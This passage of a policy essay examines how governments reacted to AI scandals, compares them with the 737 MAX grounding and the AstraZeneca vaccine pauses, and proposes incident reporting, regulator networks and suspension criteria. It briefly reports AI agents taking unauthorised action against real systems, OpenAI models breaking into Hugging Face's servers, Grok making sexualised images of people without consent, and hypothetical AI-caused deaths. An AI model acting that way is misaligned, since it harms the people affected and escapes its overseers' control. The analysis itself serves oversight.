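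Two of Bradford's conditions help explain what companies did after the incidents. A company must find it hard to leave the regulated market and hard to separate that market from the rest. Clearview met only the second condition, since it could not separate out European faces but had few European customers to lose. Chatbot companies meet only the first, since they want foreign users but can change the service country by country, as DeepSeek did with its South Korean training opt-out. OpenAI offered its opt-out across Europe in 2023, when any data protection authority there could still have suspended ChatGPT.

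## Whether the rules matched the harm

A response can spread to dozens of countries and still do little about the harm that started it. Fit is how well a rule's target, scope, timing and enforcement match that harm. Four questions test it:

- Does the rule bind whoever can prevent the harm? A law against sharing sexual deepfakes does not reach the company whose tool makes them.
- Does it cover the harmful use without catching much else? Suspending a chatbot stops the harmful use along with every other use.
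- Does it arrive in time to prevent much of the harm?
- Do authorities enforce it?

| Episode | Binds whoever can prevent the harm? | Covers the harmful use and little else? | Arrives in time? | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI rulings | Yes, Clearview itself | Yes, collecting and searching faces | No, one to four years, while the database grew tenfold | No, fines unpaid and collection continuing |
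| Italy's ChatGPT suspension | Yes, OpenAI | No, it cut off every user in Italy | Partly, ten days after the leak but four months after launch | Mostly, though a court annulled the later fine |
| Deepfake laws | Partly, people who make or share them but seldom toolmakers | Sexual deepfakes yes, but courts struck down two states' election laws | Partly, most came after the 2024 scandals | Hardly, in the case of election laws |
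| DeepSeek device bans | Yes, public employees | Mostly, though Taiwan included schools | Yes, before any known harm | Probably, since governments control the devices |
| Companion chatbot laws | Yes, the companies | Partly, reminders miss the alleged cause | No, the first came 15 months after Sewell Setzer's death | Unknown, first reports due in July 2027 |
| Grok measures | Partly, Ofcom's case covers X but not xAI | Partly, the EU ban may miss bikini pictures | Blocks in two weeks, EU ban in eleven months | Weakly, users evaded the blocks and nudification sites stayed online |

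The government device bans on DeepSeek matched the harm best, partly because they were so limited that governments only had to instruct their own staff. They may have prevented nothing, since nobody has shown that the app ever passed official secrets to Beijing. Among the other measures, the faster ones were less precise. The suspensions of ChatGPT and Grok came within two weeks of the incidents that prompted them but cut off all users, while the EU took eleven months to write a ban aimed narrowly at nudification.

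### Why rules that fit badly still spread

Badly fitting rules would not spread far if governments waited to see how they worked before adopting them. Shipan and Volden (2021) argue in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* that good policies spread and bad ones fall away only when governments learn from one another. This requires experiments others can observe, enough time to learn from them, and officials with the incentive and expertise to use the results. Such learning often fails, and one chapter describes eighteen problems for it, according to *Why Do Bad Policies So Often Spread But Good Ones Don't?*, an interview with Volden from the University of Virginia's Batten School.

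AI scandals don't meet these conditions well. Nearly every jurisdiction that acted on Grok did so within a month, too soon to measure what the first block achieved. The states that copied New York's three-hour chatbot reminder also had no results from New York to consult.

Public alarm can also lead to rules that go further than the evidence supports. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can spread alarm through a society. As people talk about a vivid case, the danger becomes easier to recall and seems more likely, so more people talk about it. Some join in because they assume the others know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet because voicing them looks callous. Campaigners and companies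 can deliberately encourage the process.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s led to evacuations and helped bring about a costly national clean-up law, although they argue that the evidence of damage to residents' health stayed weak. They accept that such cascades sometimes do good. As safeguards, they propose better insulating civil servants from sudden public demands and creating a public scientific database on risks.

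A cascade can lead many countries to regulate even if no minister looks abroad, because voters in each country read the same stories. The loosely defined estimate of three million sexualised Grok images was well suited to feeding a cascade, but the underlying fault was real. A cascade can form around a serious danger as easily as a trivial one, and officials shielded from public pressure might have left Grok alone for longer.

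### The case for acting fast and correcting later

Defenders of quick measures can argue that a poor fit matters less if the measure makes a company fix its product. Italy's order led to an option for ChatGPT users to opt out of training, DeepSeek stopped sending the text users typed to a ByteDance affiliate while South Korea had halted downloads of its app, and X restricted Grok's image editing under pressure from several governments.

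This works only on a company that wants access to the market, and Clearview did not. The regulator also has to be able to check the repair, but the governments that blocked Grok largely relied on X's assurances. The measure must also be easy to undo. Authorities lifted the three Asian blocks and Italy's suspension within weeks, but a bad statute stays until a court or a legislature removes it. A federal judge struck down California's election deepfake laws almost a year after the governor signed them. The defence is therefore much stronger for suspensions than for laws.

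Whether a quick measure was worth it depends on how much harm it prevented and what it cost. Nobody has both figures for any of the six AI episodes, and the Italian studies of the ChatGPT suspension measured only costs. Better records exist for two waves outside AI.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after take-off and killed 157.

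China grounded the model the next day. Its airlines flew 96 of the aircraft, about a quarter of the world's fleet, according to the South China Morning Post. The EU's aviation agency followed on 12 March, after several member states had acted on their own, FlightGlobal reported. Britain and Australia also imposed bans within 48 hours of the crash, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), at first said there was "no basis" for grounding the plane. It reversed itself on the afternoon of 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site. By then dozens of countries had acted, according to a list by Quartz.

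The Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety becomes a question of American leadership* (2019) describes China's decision as the trigger for the bans that followed. China decided independently, and Li Jian, deputy head of its aviation authority, said the FAA and Boeing had not answered the authority's questions about the plane's software since the first crash. Two similar crashes in five months gave the other regulators a strong shared reason to act. China's example probably also made it easier for them to break with the FAA, whose lead most had followed for decades, and each new ban made the remaining regulators look more exposed.

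On 12 March none of them knew why the planes had crashed. Investigators later traced both crashes to flight control software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. In September 2020 a congressional inquiry blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). After the Lion Air crash the FAA had estimated that, without a fix, the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

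Crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people in about 22 months of service, or roughly one every two days. At that rate, the FAA's 20-month grounding prevented about 300 deaths. The true figure could be much lower, because two crashes are too few for a reliable rate and airlines would have warned their pilots even without a ban. By the same calculation, China saved about one life by grounding the plane two days before the United States. It mattered more that regulators grounded the plane at all and did not let it back too soon.

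The 737 MAX bans pass all four tests of fit. They bound the airlines, covered one model, came within three days and were easy to enforce because regulators control their countries' airspace. They also cost Boeing around $20 billion and were slow to be lifted. When the FAA cleared the plane in November 2020, other regulators ran their own checks before following, as Reuters reported in *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX, FAA's global dominance fades*. Chinese airlines, the first to stop flying it, did not resume until January 2023.

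### The AstraZeneca pauses of March 2021

Two years later, European governments faced a similar choice about a vaccine. In early March 2021, doctors reported blood clots in a small number of people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. By 16 March, 17 EU countries had suspended its use, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, a study of the early vaccine campaigns. Other counts range from 12 to 21 European countries, probably because some include governments that withdrew only a single batch.

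The evidence of copying is better here than in any of the AI episodes outside a federal system. Germany suspended the vaccine on 15 March, after its vaccine institute found seven cases, three of them fatal, of a rare brain clot among 1.6 million vaccinated people. Italy, France and Spain followed the same day. Chancellor Angela Merkel had called the Italian prime minister, Mario Draghi, who then spoke to the French president, according to a Reuters report carried by the Majorca Daily Bulletin (2021). A senior Italian health official called his country's decision political, made to avoid parting ways with Germany. A German official denied any pressure and pointed out that smaller countries had raised the alarm first.

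On 18 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, said that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it within days. But on 7 April the EMA listed the clots as a very rare side effect, based on 86 cases among roughly 25 million people vaccinated (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022, *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*).

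#### Deaths from the delay

Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, estimated how many COVID-19 deaths a pause in vaccination would cause in Italy and France. They used a standard epidemic model, which divides the population into those who can catch the virus, those incubating it, those spreading it and those who are immune, and moves people between these groups day by day. They ran the model 1,000 times for each scenario, with small random changes. Each run covered 500 days and assumed 100,000 injections a day.

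| Length of pause | Extra COVID-19 deaths, Italy | Extra COVID-19 deaths, France | Clot deaths avoided in each country, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 | 130 | About 2 |
| 7 days | 790 | 160 | About 4 |
| 14 days | 1,700 | 430 | About 8 |
| Never resumed (500 days) | 9,000 | 1,200 | About 300 |

The last column is a recalculation. Faranda and colleagues assumed six clots per million injections and, in the worst case, that all of them were fatal, which makes 0.6 deaths a day. They compared every pause with the 500-day total of about 300 deaths, but a three-day pause avoids only three days' worth of clots, so the case against a short pause is stronger than they made it.

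The left-hand figures are probably too high, however. The model includes no other vaccine, whereas Italy kept giving Pfizer's. It applies the same 1.5% risk of death to everyone infected, regardless of age. It also never makes up the missed injections, and when Faranda and colleagues doubled the simulated vaccination rate for a while after the pause, the extra deaths fell by about half.

#### The effect on vaccination

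Many experts feared that the pauses would damage trust in all COVID-19 vaccines. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) tested for this using a difference-in-differences design, the method economists used to study the ChatGPT suspension. It compared 19 European countries that paused and then resumed with nine that never paused, over 15 weeks. First doses of any vaccine were 0.52% lower in the countries that paused, and full vaccination was 1.49% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 28 countries, the study could have missed a modest effect, and people in the nine comparison countries had also heard about the pauses.

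In Italy, trust in the AstraZeneca vaccine itself fell sharply. VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* summarises a study by four economists that compared AstraZeneca and Pfizer injections there, which had followed parallel trends until March. After the four-day suspension ended, AstraZeneca injections were 55% below the level the earlier trend implied, and two weeks later they were 58% below. People who switched to Pfizer widen this gap because each of them lowers the AstraZeneca count and raises the Pfizer count. Such switching would also explain why total vaccination barely changed in Jain and Lorgelly's comparison.

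The Italian researchers found no drop in the days when newspapers were reporting clots but officials had not yet acted, so people were reacting to the health authority. This matters for Kuran and Sunstein's cascades because an official precaution can itself be the event that makes a danger seem large. An official reassurance can partly reverse the effect. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, used a survey that was running in and around Luxembourg when the EMA made its statement. Willingness to be vaccinated had been falling steeply, but recovered substantially among people who answered just after the statement.

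#### A better rule in April

The pauses covered too many people. A French modelling study, *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* (a later brand name), found that the vaccine's benefits outweighed the risk of clots for people aged 55 and over. For young adults, who had other vaccines available, the risks were at least as large as the benefits. An age limit therefore matched the risk much better than a general halt. Germany adopted one on 31 March, when it resumed use for priority groups and people over 60, and 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study had age restrictions by April.

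This supports the argument for acting fast and correcting later, since governments reached a sensible rule within a month. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a review of 12 studies, suggests that pressure from the pauses may have made regulators investigate faster. It found little sign that the pauses slowed vaccination in Europe. The vaccine's benefit was much larger than its harm. *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit* (Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by the EMA, estimated that the vaccine prevented about 14,000 COVID-19 deaths in the EU and neighbouring countries by the end of 2021, compared with 503 reported cases of the clotting disorder.

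### What separates the plane from the vaccine

In both waves, regulators acted within days on a handful of cases, and the suspected danger turned out to be real. The main difference was what happened to people while regulators waited for evidence. Passengers whose MAX flights were cancelled took other aircraft, usually safer ones, while people whose vaccinations were postponed stayed exposed to the virus. Pugh and colleagues cite estimates that the virus killed about 0.3% of unvaccinated people infected in their late fifties and 8.3% of those over 80. They write that the harm from a pause depends on how many people it delays, how likely they are to die if infected and how common the virus is at the time.

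The scale of the danger also differed. Two crashes had killed 346 people on a fleet of about 400 aircraft, whereas Germany had three deaths among 1.6 million people vaccinated. Evidence on the plane came faster, with signs by the third day that the two crashes were alike, while the EMA took four weeks to accept that the vaccine probably caused the clots. A pause does little harm if the answer comes quickly, but the vaccine pauses ended before the EMA reached that conclusion.

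South Africa suffered more than any European country from copying a precaution designed for other conditions. In April 2021 it paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for two weeks after American health officials recommended a pause. The United States had plenty of two other vaccines, but South Africa had no alternative, and according to PLOS Blogs its third large wave of infections was about to begin.

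Blocking Grok's image editing was closer to the grounding of the plane than to the vaccine pauses. The harm was large, and anyone who wanted a chatbot could use a rival that refused to undress people. Time limits on companion chatbots for teenagers are harder to compare with either case. Nobody knows how many users would lose help they value, or how many the limits would protect.

### What it would take to judge an AI measure

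Drug regulators could assess the AstraZeneca vaccine in weeks because they knew how many people had received it and how many clots of that kind to expect without it. Aviation regulators can calculate accident rates because they know how many flights take off. AI incident databases contain thousands of reports but don't count the conversations or images without problems, so nobody can work out an incident rate from them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate came closest to measuring a rate when it sampled the images that Grok made on X. A similar sample taken a month after X's promise, and checked for consent as well as clothing, would show what the restrictions changed.

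The outcome must also be common enough to measure. Suppose a state has 100 teenage suicides a year. Chance alone will move that number by about ten in either direction, so a chatbot law that prevented five deaths would have no detectable effect on the total. Researchers would need to measure something more frequent, such as how often a chatbot continues a conversation about self-harm when testers give it the same script each month.

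The third requirement is a comparison group. The American chatbot laws take effect on different dates in different states, so researchers could make the kind of comparison that Jain and Lorgelly made. That comparison would fail if companies changed the product everywhere at once, because the change would also reach states without a law in effect, just as news of the vaccine pauses reached countries that had not paused. Researchers would then have to compare the product before and after the change, or compare it with a rival product that did not change.

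The last thing to measure is where the users and the harm went. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped in Italy during the ChatGPT block, and most of the popular nudification sites stayed online on the first day of the EU ban. If users of a blocked tool switch to one with weaker safeguards, the number of victims may not fall, and a count of images made with the blocked tool would not show this.

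## How governments can prepare for the next incident

Governments that acted quickly after AI incidents mostly used powers or texts they already had, so preparing for the next one seems sensible. What a government should prepare depends partly on how much it thinks a crisis can achieve, and people who want stricter AI rules disagree about that.

### Whether to plan around a crisis

Many people hope for a "warning shot", a smaller disaster or near miss that alerts people to a greater danger. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that work on binding international rules has stalled and that a major AI crisis could quickly restart it, but that the results wouldn't be good by default. Past crises have often led to new rules, and the quality of those rules depended heavily on who had prepared.

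Chatham House draws on three past crises. In 2008, governments could respond to the banking collapse through existing central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and they tightened bank supervision afterwards. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber attacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. COVID-19 did far more damage than either, yet there is still no strong international system for handling similar threats.

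In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm describes American laws that also drew on proposals written before a crisis. The terms of the 2008 bank rescue largely followed a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A commission on cyber security published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on them. Within weeks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act.

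These examples are all laws that passed, so they can't show how many finished drafts still failed to pass after a crisis. The PATRIOT Act also shows a risk of relying on ready proposals, since officials may have already wanted them for other reasons.

Sceptics doubt that people will recognise an AI incident as a warning. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that controls intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI.

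The forum essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a warning shot to succeed. The event has to happen, and early enough to matter. It must be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it, and must turn against further AI development instead of wanting more AI for protection. A workable policy must also be ready. After an AI-assisted pandemic, people could easily fail to blame AI, since scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and they might want more AI to develop vaccines. The essay concludes that there may be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

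Governments may also respond with the wrong rule. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* warns that they might restrict the release of AI systems while letting companies train stronger ones in private. One reader replied that such limits would reduce revenue and investment, and so slow development. Another answered that society would lose the chance to find problems in weaker systems first. People who have thought about the subject for years disagree about whether this measure would help, so ministers are unlikely to settle the question in a week.

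The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both value preparation. Elmore says that a warning shot achieves only as much as the work done before it, and the list of eight conditions includes a ready policy. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that preparation matters especially if the response could turn out well or badly. It also acknowledges that researchers who believe the risks are very high have a motive to overstate ambiguous evidence.

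Most of the sceptics want far more than a chatbot rule, usually a halt to the development of superintelligence. Scandals such as Grok's are weak evidence about whether a crisis could achieve that. They do support the narrower claim that a prepared text can pass, because the EU added its ban on nudification tools to a bill already in the legislative process. Blame was also easy to assign in that case because Grok had posted the images under its own name.

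*You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* recommends that every organisation working on AI policy list specific tasks for its one to three most likely crises and update the list twice a year. The author had heard from people who found such planning very helpful when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. This is weak evidence, but a list takes little time to write.

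### Duties to report incidents

Regulators learned of Clearview AI and the ChatGPT leak from the press. Mandatory incident reporting is meant to inform them sooner and give them facts that journalists can't get. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how the three define an incident.

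| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | August 2026, though the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest |
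| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Same definition as California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

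The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general models in August 2026, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

California's definition would not have covered any of the incidents that started a regulatory wave. The ChatGPT leak injured nobody, and Sewell Setzer's death did not involve stolen weights or a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Grok's sexual deepfakes also fall outside every category. The EU's definition is broad enough to cover Grok's images or a death like Setzer's, but only when the system or model belongs to a class the act covers.

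Neither American nor European law deals well with near misses. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Most such events would not count as incidents under a definition that requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. Companies also can't report what they don't notice. One study cited by Sidhu and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in AI cloud services, so regulators also need a way for users to report incidents.

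In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies of 19 countries and the EU, none of which is home to a developer of the most advanced models. They found much weaker duties outside the EU. Of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, only six set a fixed deadline, ranging from six hours in two Indian cyber security guidelines to the EU's graduated schedule. The others use phrases such as "promptly", leave the deadline to later rules or don't specify one.

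A duty to report "promptly" sets no clear deadline, so it is hard to tell when a company has broken it. Schwab and colleagues also found that 19 of the 27 provisions they reviewed state no penalty. Outside the EU, they found no binding rule in force that requires model providers to report incidents. Eight of the jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no reporting duty at all. The study is a working draft with figures from 30 July 2026, but the gaps are too large for small corrections to matter.

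A government can close most of these gaps alone. It needs to specify who must report, what triggers a report, how many hours they have and what happens if they don't report. India plans to leave out the last part in its incident database, where reporting would carry no threat of a penalty, so that companies speak more freely. That seems sensible for near misses, but it is harder to defend when someone has died.

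No country in the study has a body that combines reports from different companies. If three chatbots start giving the same dangerous advice, each company may report its own case, but nobody is responsible for spotting the pattern.

### Regulator networks

Two international networks already connect the regulators who handle AI scandals. The Global Privacy Assembly brings together data protection authorities, and the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, founded in November 2022, does the same for regulators of online content.

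On 23 February 2026 the Assembly's enforcement group published the *Joint statement on AI-generated imagery and the protection of privacy* (2026), a response to image generators built into social networks. The signatories ask companies for safeguards against intimate images made without consent, clear information, a quick way to have images removed and extra protection for children. According to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, 61 authorities signed the statement. They include five Canadian offices, three Mexican offices and two EU bodies, so the headline of Jahangir (2026), *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes*, overstates the number of countries.

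The statement came seven weeks after the first official action on Grok and announced no joint investigation. The signatories "aim to share information" as far as their own laws allow. The statement is still useful to companies because it lists in one document what dozens of authorities will ask for.

The online safety network offered less help that winter. On 22 January 2026, between the Grok blocks and the European Commission's formal case, it adopted a position on age checks, which was unrelated to Grok. Digital Policy Alert lists nine jurisdictions that backed the position, including Britain, Australia and Fiji, but none of the three countries that blocked Grok. In the eSafety Commissioner's *New cross-border roadmap to regulate online harms* (2024), Australia's online safety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said the members share a difficulty because they are "national entities mandated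 to regulate a complex set of global harms" and most of the companies are based abroad.

Members of the Global Online Safety Regulators Network compare methods in working groups and maintain an index of one another's rules, according to its *GOSRN Annual Report 2025* (2026). They do not enforce rules together. When Jahangir asked regulators in January how they were cooperating on Grok, none gave details. South Korea's regulator had suggested earlier that the network could one day lead joint investigations, if members had the will and the legal authority.

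Joint investigations have worked on a smaller scale, as when Canada's federal and provincial offices investigated Clearview AI together. Those offices work in one country under similar laws, so their success may be hard to repeat across borders. Britain and Australia also investigated Clearview together but ruled separately, and Europe's task force on ChatGPT was slow to report even though its members apply the same law.

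These difficulties suggest that regulators should sign agreements on sharing evidence before an incident, while lawyers have time to check them. Chatham House also proposes cross-border teams of technical experts, modelled on those the World Health Organization sends to disease outbreaks. It would base them in the international network of AI safety institutes, which already test models together. Small regulators would benefit most, because few of them can examine a model themselves.

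### Criteria for suspending and restoring a service

In the ChatGPT and Grok cases, the companies learned what would end a suspension only when the order arrived or later. Before an incident, a regulator could publish its conditions for imposing and lifting a suspension. These might cover how serious the harm must be, whether the regulator must first ask the company to switch off the faulty feature, and what the company must show before the service returns.

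Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a service, and courts could review how officials used these powers. Banking rules have a similar automatic trigger. International regulators score the largest banks, and a bank that passes a threshold faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, propose similar thresholds for involving other countries.

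Scoring AI harms is harder than scoring banks. An automatic trigger covers only the harms its drafters foresaw, so one written for data leaks would not have covered Grok's images. Companies can also use published thresholds to work out how much harm they can cause before regulators act. Using criteria to guide officials' decisions therefore seems safer than acting automatically on a formula.

The case for setting criteria in advance is strongest for decisions to restore access to a blocked service. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok in January after assurances from the company, while Reuters reporters were still getting it to sexualise photographs of people who had not consented. A regulator could prepare a few hundred test requests and publish the pass mark, but keep the requests secret so that the company cannot adjust its model to them. A small team would need a day or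 two to run the test.

### End dates and reviews

An emergency measure without an end date, such as Australia's ban on DeepSeek on government devices, stays in place until somebody decides to remove it, and officials have little reason to take that risk. An end date avoids this problem because the measure lapses unless somebody decides to renew it. Emergency orders under the GDPR's one-stop shop, for example, have a three-month limit.

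An end date does not guarantee a serious review. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act an end date of December 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A review works better when the reviewers will have new information by the end date. European governments could resume AstraZeneca vaccinations within days in 2021 because the European Medicines Agency had promised an assessment that week. If a government suspended a chatbot, the equivalent would be to repeat the tests that justified the suspension.

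Statutes need reviews more than suspensions do, because legislators are under less pressure to return to the subject. California's SB 243 doesn't require companies to report data until July 2027, when the state will already have a second chatbot law in force. A clause scheduling a review six months after the first data arrive would give legislators evidence to examine.

### Clauses that others can adopt

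American legislators have reused ready-made text widely, even when it contained outdated wording. In a recent example, they did so without a scandal to prompt them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois as a set that appears to be deliberately coordinated. The laws share their scope, definitions and main duties, and the Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, adds audits by independent firms. A draft federal bill published in June builds on the same template.

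New York originally planned to define an incident by its scale, as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It adopted California's wording instead so that companies have one definition to follow in both states, but that definition's gaps now apply in both.

International agreements can also be drafted in advance. The United States led the drafting of limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, years before governments were willing to adopt them. Governments adopted the draft in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Chatham House concludes from such cases that governments should settle an agreement's scope and main duties early, leave other parts adjustable to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement.

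Other countries could adapt the EU's ban on nudification tools, since the EU has already spent months negotiating its test for general chatbots. They should first decide whether their version will cover pictures of people in bikinis, which the EU's may miss.

### Smaller states and companies

A small country cannot license or tax the companies that build the most advanced models, and a company can afford to leave its market. If several countries act together, a company loses more by leaving. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have more than 400 million people in total, nearly as many as the EU, but they negotiated with X separately over Grok and settled for different terms. If they had set common conditions, they could have demanded a single, tested fix.

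Smaller governments also save work by sharing findings, as the Australian states did with DeepSeek. Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Andorra signed the privacy statement on AI images, and none of the three could have got companies to read it by issuing it alone. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that 20 governments and the EU adopted A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026. Countries that stay out of such talks risk having to live with rules that others write, as poorer economies did after 2008 with banking rules that richer ones wrote.

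A modest domestic measure can work too. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on the country's commercial websites now identify themselves as AI because the consumer agency recommended it, though companies resisted at first. One interview is weak evidence, but the recommendation was specific and inexpensive to follow. DeepSeek likewise complied when Greece told it to name a representative.

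The most direct way to end a wave of regulation is for the company to fix its product before governments choose a measure. X promised to stop Grok undressing real people only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked it. If X had switched the feature off on 5 January, when Ofcom first demanded an explanation, governments might never have blocked Grok, though the investigations would probably have continued.

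### An invented incident on days 1, 10 and 90

Suppose an update makes an American chatbot give wrong insulin doses to people who write in the language of one country of ten million. Four users go to hospital on the first day. The country has adopted all of the measures above.

| Measure | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The company tells the regulator within 24 hours | It has identified the update as the cause and counted the affected conversations | The regulator publishes the case, including near misses |
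| Regulator network | Partners abroad receive the report | They have put the same questions in their own languages and found the fault in a second one | Each authority uses the shared evidence in its own case |
| Published criteria | The regulator suspends answers about medicine doses and leaves the rest running | The company passes a secret test and the answers return | The regulator repeats the test to see whether the repair has lasted |
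| End date | The order will lapse after 30 days | The regulator lifts it early | No emergency order remains in force |
| Model clause | Too early to be useful | Ministers publish a prepared draft on testing medical answers | Parliament debates it with the evidence from the case |
| Early repair by the company | It withdraws the update | The repair covers every language | It explains why its own tests missed the fault |

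Without these measures, the regulator might first read about the doses in a newspaper on day 4 and block the whole chatbot on day 6. On day 10, it would have to decide whether to believe the company when it says the problem is gone.

The example assumes the company wants to keep its users in the country. A company that behaved as Clearview did would send no report and ignore the order. The regulator would then have to warn the public and ask app stores and search engines to stop directing people to the service.
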